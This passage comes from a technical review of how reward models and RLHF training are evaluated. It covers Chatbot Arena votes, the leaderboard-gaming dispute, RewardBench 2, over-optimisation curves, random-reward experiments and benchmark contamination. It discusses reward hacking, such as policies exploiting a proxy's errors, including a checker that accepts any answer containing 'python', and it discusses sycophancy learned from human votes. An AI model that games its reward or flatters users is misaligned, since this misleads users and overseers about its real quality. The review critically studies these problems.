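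Movva and colleagues then trained a reward model on the Arena votes. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, the model chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reversing the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases raised its accuracy to 46.2% without a measurable loss elsewhere. After a similar correction to the leaderboard, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, more than the best reward model's gain in PPE.

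PPE does not test honesty or resistance to harmful requests, and the team removed unsafe prompts from both the training data and the Arena votes used to test reward models. The team also judged the trained policies only by votes and did not measure their capability separately, so a policy could have gained its 38 points by being correct more often, or by sounding more confident and refusing less.

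One remedy is to ask voters more than one question. For *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report by the participant-recruitment company Prolific, people compared two models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, then chose an overall winner. The report finds that people favour substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that a model trained on their pooled judgements would still learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

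A single rating also hides disagreement among voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examined about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025 and found pairs of models whose relative ranking reverses from one language to another.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published a wider criticism of Chatbot Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Using data on two million comparisons and 243 models, they found that some large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Companies with proprietary models also received more of the site's data, because their models appeared more often and stayed on the site longer. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

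To estimate how much Arena data helps, the team trained models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test several versions and that LMArena's policy had been public since March 2024. It also pointed out that an LLM judge, not human voters, decides the results on ArenaHard. By LMArena's calculation, choosing the best of 50 private tests adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. The critics' much larger estimate came from a simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, says this simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model.

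The 11-point figure reflects luck among identical versions. Real versions differ, and a developer who tests 27 can release the one users like best. LMArena considers this a legitimate way to find a better model. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the site. They disagree partly about whether pleasing Arena users makes a model better.

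Llama 4 is an example of how far the two can differ. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Findeis and colleagues compared that version with the public release on the same prompts. On their scale, the Arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic, meaning it showed more of both traits in nearly every pair of responses.

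Most of these complaints don't apply to the PPE experiment, because Frick and colleagues published the ratings of all nine policies and paired the models evenly. The concern about fitting a model to Arena is harder to dismiss. Seven eighths of the training prompts came from the site, so the policies were trained on the kinds of request that voters later sent. This was true of all nine, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them, but it may account for part of their lead over the starting model.

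## Reward models judged by capability benchmarks: RewardBench 2

Preference Proxy Evaluations tested reward models against public votes. In June 2025, Malik and colleagues introduced RewardBench 2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They considered preferences too subjective as a target, so they used questions with right and wrong answers. They then checked whether benchmark scores predict how well language models do on standard tests. Their abstract calls the benchmark "highly correlated with downstream performance". Nearly all of the downstream tests measure skill, which limits what the correlation can show about alignment.

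### One right answer among four

Each item in the original *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, so guessing scores 50%. Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement lists hard chat prompts as a separate category.

Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, which keeps the benchmark separate from the tests it is meant to predict. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

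| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a related one |
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a model should not fulfil |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
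| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

Ties has its own scoring rule. A reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets more credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

Only the Safety domain is directly about values. Factuality is borderline, because people want assistants to tell the truth, but a reward model needs knowledge to spot a false statement. The other four domains test whether a reward model can recognise competent work.

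The overall score is the plain average of six domains, so Safety counts for a sixth. Malik and colleagues left out areas where people disagree about what a model should do, such as subjective questions. Each remaining safety item compares one noncompliant answer with three compliant ones, so a reward model that generally favors refusals could score well. The domain also does little to separate the best reward models. Among 21 leading ones, Safety scores range from 88 to 97, compared with 35 to 66 for precise instruction following.

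### Selecting one of sixteen answers

The first downstream test used best-of-N sampling. Tülu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, generated 16 answers to each question. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest, and the team graded the selected answers.

The questions came from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval+ for programming, PopQA for factual recall, BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning, IFEval for following instructions, and AlpacaEval 2, which reports a win rate from an LLM judge. None tests honesty under pressure or how a model handles harmful requests.

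A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with its average on the seven tests. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and Math predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

The reward model only picks from sixteen existing answers, so the best-of-N result measures how well it recognises correct ones. Most of RewardBench 2 measures the same thing with different questions. Developers can use the correlation between the two to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the reward model would make a policy more honest or less harmful.

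The size of the correlation also depends on which model writes the answers. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, but these got so many of their sixteen answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. They used the weaker model because selection could improve its results more.

### Training with PPO

For the second test, Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT using PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores on nine benchmarks. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

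| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tülu model, with data that matched the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from a Tülu model, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tülu model, with other data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

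For the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score brought no further gain. Their policies all finished within 1.2 points of one another. Most of that variation could be chance, because two reward models with identical listed settings produced policies that differed by 0.8 points.

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers, yet they were poor at training the policy. Two reward models allow a nearly controlled comparison, because they learned from the same data at the same learning rate but one started from Tülu and the other from Llama. The Llama version scored higher on RewardBench 2 (72.6 against 68.0), but its policy averaged 54.5, barely above the starting model, while the Tülu version's policy averaged 60.4. Tülu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, so a difference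 in later training was enough to cause the problem. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result therefore depends on which reward models are included. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation is about 0.7 for all 17 reward models and about −0.7 without the three trained on flipped labels. The benchmark can identify a very bad reward model, but in this experiment it could not rank the good ones. Other reward model benchmarks, including the human-preference part of PPE, showed the same pattern. Each PPO figure is also the best result from several checkpoints and training settings, so it shows what a reward model can achieve under favourable conditions.

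Malik and colleagues do not name the nine PPO tests, but published scores for the same models show that none of them measures safety. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of twelve tests, one of which is an average of six safety tests. Malik and colleagues drew their nine from this suite and say they excluded HumanEval and DROP. That leaves ten, so one more must be missing. Without the safety average, the remaining nine scores average 54.0 for the starting model and 60.3 for the DPO version, which matches the reported figures apart from rounding. Leaving out any other test instead would put the starting model at 55.3 or higher.

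The omission matters because the safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 between the starting model and the DPO version, while the nine-test average rose by about 6 points. The same stage of training lowered safety from 94.4 to 89.0 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and from 87.7 to 85.5 in the 405-billion-parameter version. Malik and colleagues report no safety scores for the policies they trained with PPO, so those policies may have become safer or less safe.

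The nine tests also measure more than skill. The DPO version's score on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge may partly reward style, rose from 12.4 to 33.5, which accounts for more than a third of its overall gain. Its score on TruthfulQA, the closest of the nine to a test of honesty, rose from 46.8 to 56.1, though Lambert and colleagues class TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge.

### How errors grow under optimisation

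To find out why accurate reward models can produce poor policies, researchers have used a second reward model in place of human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as this "gold" reward model. The proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 90,000 comparisons.

Two formulas describe the rise and fall of the stand-in's score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true gain, as the stand-in measures it, is then

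best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-N, the true gain peaks at d = α / (2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, it peaks at 1.0 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, and larger proxies did better because their β was lower.

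The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A similar curve appears in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, measuring quality by win rates that GPT-4 judged.

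These curves help explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-16 results better than PPO results. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 1.8 for 16 answers and about 10 for 60,000. Best-of-16 therefore stops early on the curve, before a proxy's errors do much damage. PPO can go much further, although KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because reinforcement learning needs a larger divergence for the same gain.

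The square-root rule of Aouad and colleagues also implies that the KL limit on the policy should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit wastes some of the available gain, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. They experimented with best-of-N and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

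### Why equal accuracy can hide different errors

Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. The expected true gain is then

gain in reward × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the reward model picks the better of two answers 75% of the time and half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, more optimisation never makes the answers worse. The falling curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* show that real errors do not follow this pattern. Some may be systematic. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers will make more serious mistakes as the policy learns to write longer ones, even though its accuracy on a fixed set of answers could still be 75%.

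Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely accuracy and policy quality are related. They trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the stand-in for the truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the team optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the stand-in, using identical settings, and calculated

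share of gain kept = (score of proxy's policy − starting score) / (score of stand-in's policy − starting score)

The stand-in supplied all of these scores. The rank correlation between this share and preference accuracy on the original RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative about the share, but policies whose reward models had similar accuracy could get quite different results.

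The team also found different degrees of over-optimisation at similar accuracy. Heavy best-of-N selection caused almost no decline in the true score when the reward model with no flipped labels served as the truth, but the score eventually fell for nearly every proxy when the model with 15% flipped labels served as the truth. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they are not independent evidence.

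### A reward that is easier to learn from

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spread by the variance of rewards across the answers the policy is likely to write. If those answers all receive nearly the same reward, training does little to make any of them more likely.

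They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

A policy might write two answers equally often, with one reward model scoring them 0.9 and 0.1 and another scoring them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models rank the answers correctly, but the variances are 0.16 and 0.0001, so the theorem's minimum training time is about 12 times as long for the second. Putting the two models on a common scale won't necessarily fix this, because the second model's large score gaps may be between answers that the policy almost never writes.

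In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, all adjusted to the same scale, and again used another reward model as the ground truth. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had deliberately narrow gaps between its scores, with a variance of 0.111. Another had a variance of 0.630 and ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the ground truth.

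After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the artificial one with perfect accuracy, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy also mattered more in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell if the reward model was imperfect. More accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true quality at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

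Wide gaps between rewards don't help if the reward model ranks responses wrongly. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the least accurate reward model had the largest reward variance for every policy. Its own reward rose fastest, but true quality did not rise as quickly. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so a single leaderboard can't identify the best one for every policy.

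If two reward models train the same policy for the same number of steps and one produces a better policy, that reward model may judge answers better, or it may only leave wider gaps between the scores of answers this policy tends to write. Longer runs and comparisons at equal KL divergence help distinguish these explanations. A similar difference in score gaps could explain Malik and colleagues' results for reward models built from Llama, but they did not report reward variance for those runs.

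Two studies disagree about which answers a benchmark should use. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with good accuracy on other models' answers but poor accuracy on the policy's own were bad at training the policy. The results probably differ because the teams produced reward model errors in different ways. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped labels, which should hurt a reward model on all kinds of answers. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training answers, which made their reward models good at judging some kinds of answers and bad at judging others.

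### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the choice. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They then used each model to train a policy starting from Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the scores of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

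Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each correct choice and judged whether the reward model's reasons matched it. In one example, the reward model correctly chose a reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but it credited the reply's bullet points, whereas the reference credited its empathy. A policy trained on such choices can learn to produce bullet points instead of empathy. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference judgements, the reasons did not match the reference for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

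Lai and colleagues combine the two checks in a fidelity score, which is the share of all pairs where both the choice and the reasons are right. For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is

74.7% × (1 − 0.590) = 30.6%

Across the trained policies, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with performance after RLHF at 0.37, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.95. The contrast was similar on RewardBench 2 (0.38 versus 0.92) and on PPE's human-preference data (0.22 versus 0.96).

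However, the contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 for fidelity. Checking the reasons would have warned developers about one reward model that failed badly, but it was only slightly better than accuracy at ranking the rest. The fidelity score also relies on Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations and to judge whether a reward model's reasons match them, and a choice can have more than one good reason.

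*R-Align* then trained reward models that were rewarded only when both their choice and their reasons were right. The best of them raised the policy's average on eight tests from 53.9 to 61.7, while a reward model of the same size that learned from choices alone raised it to 59.4. With the best reward model, the policy's entire gain came from three tests of conversation, on which it improved by 13 to 34 points. Its scores on the other five tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions, each fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. "RLHF performance" in *R-Align* therefore combines skill and conversational quality, and none of the eight tests is designed to measure honesty or the handling of harmful requests.

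### What a correlation with tests of skill can show

Tests with checkable answers have an advantage. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that researchers often train a reward model on human approval and then use human approval again to judge the resulting policy. A flaw in people's judgement would then affect both training and evaluation, and nobody would notice it. A mathematics test does not share that flaw, but it can't detect whether the policy's values have changed.

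A reward model could therefore do well on RewardBench 2 despite poor judgement about harm. Suppose one scored 25 in Safety, the level expected from guessing, and 85 in each of the other five domains. Its average would be 75, enough to rank among the 21 leading models. It might also be excellent at picking correct answers to mathematics problems, in which case the best-of-16 test would not reveal its poor judgement about harm.

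A good average also doesn't show that the Safety domain predicts safe behaviour. Better reward models tend to do better in many domains, so Safety scores could correlate with mathematics results without affecting how a policy responds to a harmful request. Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety prompts had a rank correlation of 0.53 with how well PPO policies did on safety prompts, as judged by the stand-in. Accuracy on hard chat prompts predicted the same results almost equally well, at 0.52, so general quality would explain both figures.

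A reward model's Safety score may also depend partly on the model it was built from. Ai2's reward models built from the DPO version of Tülu scored 86.0 on Safety, while those built from the supervised version scored 89.8. This matches the drop in safety between the two Tülu models. Other values can also pass from a base model to a reward model.

A higher score after training is ambiguous even as evidence about skill, because the reward model may have recognised correct answers more reliably or its rewards may have been easier to learn from. Some policies improve on mathematics benchmarks even when trained on random rewards. To support a claim about alignment, Malik and colleagues could have run the six safety tests in the Tülu 3 suite on all 17 PPO policies and checked whether reward models with higher Safety scores produced safer policies.

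## Benchmark gains from random rewards

A higher score on a test of skill doesn't show that the reward measured skill. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with random rewards for its mathematics answers, and its score on a standard benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raise scores.

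### Five rules for the reward

The experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares each final answer with the true one and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. No reward model takes part. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem the policy writes 16 answers, and every answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

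Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, under five reward rules. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

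| Reward | Which answers earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match the most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put a final answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

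Under random rewards, the average advantage of a right answer is zero. When most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, most of the penalised answers are right too, so the share of right answers among those rewarded doesn't explain why random rewards help.

The effect depended on the starting model. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards. The OLMo models improved clearly only with informative rewards.

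Part of Qwen's gain reflects a low starting score. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless placeholder text in front of each problem, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the standard chat template lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat showing the model a few worked examples, which requires no training.

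### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one batch of answers can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With the usual setting of 0.2, a token in a rewarded answer stops affecting training once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a token in a penalised answer stops affecting it once its probability drops below 0.8 times its old value.

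Between these limits, random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally on average. Clipping removes the upward pushes above the upper limit and the downward pushes below the lower one, so it tends to pull the probability back towards its old value. The effect differs between common and rare tokens. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so clipping can only push the token up. For a token with an old probability of 0.02, the downward pull begins at 0.024. Over many updates, the policy would concentrate on the outputs it already favours.

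Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, which suggests that writing code more often accounts for much of the gain from random rewards. Most of the Llama and OLMo models wrote no code. One OLMo model wrote it in 98% of its answers but was right less often when it did.

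But code does not fully explain the gains. When the team withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

Researchers also dispute the role of clipping. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, runs without clipping showed no gain on average, though a few improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, often saw gains without clipping and sometimes saw declines with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction clipping makes. But the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, so a much smaller correction could still add up if it pushed in a consistent direction. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence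 against the clipping explanation than this comparison of sizes.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already seen the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text. Neither model completed any problem from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model.

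If a model remembers an answer but doesn't reliably give it, training could raise its score without teaching it any mathematics. This explanation is compatible with the clipping explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that remembered answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping can only make more likely.

To remove memory from the test, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step and once with ten-step calculations. Because the answers often had long decimals, they gave partial credit:

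reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(error / size of true answer, 1)

An answer of 50.4 to a problem whose solution is 50 would receive a reward of about 0.80. With correct rewards, the policy improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, but these gains largely disappeared on the ten-step problems. Reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

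Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment supports this conclusion, but besides being new, its problems differed from MATH-500 in requiring long, exact calculations. The model often got these calculations wrong, so it may have lacked a reliable way of solving the problems that random rewards could strengthen.

Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, an American school competition, allow a more natural comparison. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

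In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the full text, including the problem. Llama became worse at predicting both. The team then restored parts of layers 18 to 20 to their state before reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, but did not change on LiveMathBench questions.

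Their definition of a leaked question is loose, though, because it covers any question in the older benchmarks that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions where the model had only learned to present its answer properly. They also treated the Minerva mathematics benchmark as contaminated, although Qwen could complete only 0.4% of its problems in Wu and colleagues' test. In a more selective experiment, Yan and colleagues weakened the suspected memory neurons only when a detector found a leak. This reversed 19 of 128 gains on MATH-500, so memory probably explains some of the improvement, but most of it remains unexplained by this experiment.

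### A strong starting model

Chen and colleagues think that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Suppose that n of a group of G answers are right. Random rewards misdirect some of the credit that right answers should have received, and the expected loss is

n × (G − n) / G

For 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. The loss also varies less from group to group when 14 are right, which would make training steadier for a strong model.

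The formula doesn't explain why a strong model improves. It gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are right. At every value of n, the expected loss equals the full credit a perfect reward would have given, so right answers receive no push on average.

The experimental evidence is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues applied random rewards to a Llama model already trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test problems, gained much less.

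So contamination alone can't produce a large gain. But the experiment doesn't show whether a large gain requires contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it in both the Llama model's base model and the model it learned from.

### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses random-reward training to find out what a model can already do. The paper proves that, if the rewards are independent of the answers and nothing else in training depends on correctness, replacing the answer key with any other would not change the distribution of training runs. Any improvement must then come from the starting model, the prompts and the training procedure.

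Their main experiments use versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points before post-training, and newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment they replaced every training question with random tokens. Half the runs kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and write the answer in a set format, while the other half had only the random tokens. Before this training, the model scored 20.5% on real test problems. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5%. Without it, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

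Contamination can't easily explain this result, because the training inputs contained no questions for the model to remember and the test problems were new. More likely, the instruction prompted the model to work as it would on a real mathematics problem, and in some runs chance updates strengthened that behaviour.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the answers during training explains the gains. They took one version of the model from the end of pretraining and another from shortly afterwards, when training on more specialised data had begun. Both learned from the same answers and random rewards. When the later version wrote the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. Chen and colleagues' formula can't explain this difference, because the number of right answers and the rewards they received were the same for both versions.

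These results favour Shao and colleagues' broad idea that training brings out behaviour the model already has, but they don't show that clipping is responsible. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning on solutions with masked numbers, which suggests that the effect is not specific to GRPO. The results also don't show whether the model gained access to a deeper ability or just learned a more reliable way to produce answers.

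The gains were unreliable. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 points, and only three versions averaged a gain of more than 10 points.

### The random-reward control run

A capability gain after training is therefore not evidence that the reward carried information. Researchers can test whether it did with a control run that uses random rewards:

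gain from the reward's information = gain with the real reward − gain with random rewards

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so the reward's information accounts for 7.7 points, or about a quarter of the gain. For OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining, Mao and colleagues measured average gains of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones, which puts the share at about 95%. Without the random-reward control, a reader couldn't tell these cases apart.

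One control run is not enough, because results with random rewards can vary widely from run to run. Correct and random rewards may also produce equal scores while changing the model in different ways. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of Python rose and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, whereas with random rewards its use of Python stayed high. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running such controls and testing several model families.

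If a reward model gives graded scores, researchers could shuffle the scores among the answers to each prompt. This would preserve the spread of the scores, which affects how fast a policy learns, but remove their connection to the answers. With DPO, researchers could choose the preferred and rejected answers at random. Malik and colleagues' reward models with flipped labels can't replace these random controls, because a reversed reward still carries information.

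Outperforming the random control shows that the reward contained some information, but that information need not be about values. In the mathematics experiments, the reward indicated which answers were correct. A reward model trained on preferences might outperform the control because it gives higher scores to correct mathematics or to long answers, and neither would make the policy more honest. Tests of honesty or safety need the same control, because random rewards might strengthen an existing tendency to admit doubt or refuse requests and raise those scores too.

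These experiments are only partly comparable to training with a preference-trained reward model. They rewarded answers to problems with known solutions, mostly with a 1 or 0, and did not measure honesty or how the models handled harmful requests. Shao and colleagues also trained without RLHF's usual KL penalty, which might limit the drift that random rewards cause.

Preference-trained reward models also make systematic errors, such as overrating long answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it. In one arithmetic experiment it describes, a policy trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. A control run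 with random rewards would not reproduce such errors, so researchers would also need one that rewards length directly.

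## Win rates from LLM judges, and what they reward

A test with checkable answers can't grade a condolence letter or career advice. For open-ended requests like these, researchers usually rely on win rates from an LLM judge. They use the win rate as a proxy for human preference, and many papers on reward models present it as their measure of alignment.

### How verdicts become a score

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe one widely used benchmark, AlpacaEval, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It has 805 fixed instructions. The policy and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and returns the probability that the policy's answer is better. The score is

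win rate = 100 × average of P(judge prefers the policy's answer)

A policy identical to the baseline would therefore score 50.

Arena-Hard-Auto uses 500 prompts and a more elaborate judging procedure. In the original version, which *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied, the judge first writes its own answer, then reasons about the two answers being compared and rates the difference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair once in each order, to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. A Bradley-Terry model turns the resulting 1,000 verdicts into a score.

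The Arena-Hard score is much more stable than the individual verdicts behind it. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers repeatedly on the current version, v2.0, with nothing changed between runs. The score moved by about one point, but the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. These changes went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the score, but they would not cancel out for a developer who used the same verdicts to label individual pairs for DPO.

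*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses these benchmarks in a typical way. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks features such as length and bold text, and held those neurons constant. They then used the reward model to choose answer pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. They evaluated alignment with AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10. With one 2-billion-parameter reward model, the correction raised a Llama policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%.

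The comparison is well controlled because both policies started from the same model and only the reward model's choices differed. But it mainly shows that GPT-4 Turbo chose one policy's answers slightly more often. In the team's four TruthfulQA comparisons, the correction changed scores by between −0.3 and +1.0 points.

### Style, errors and sarcasm

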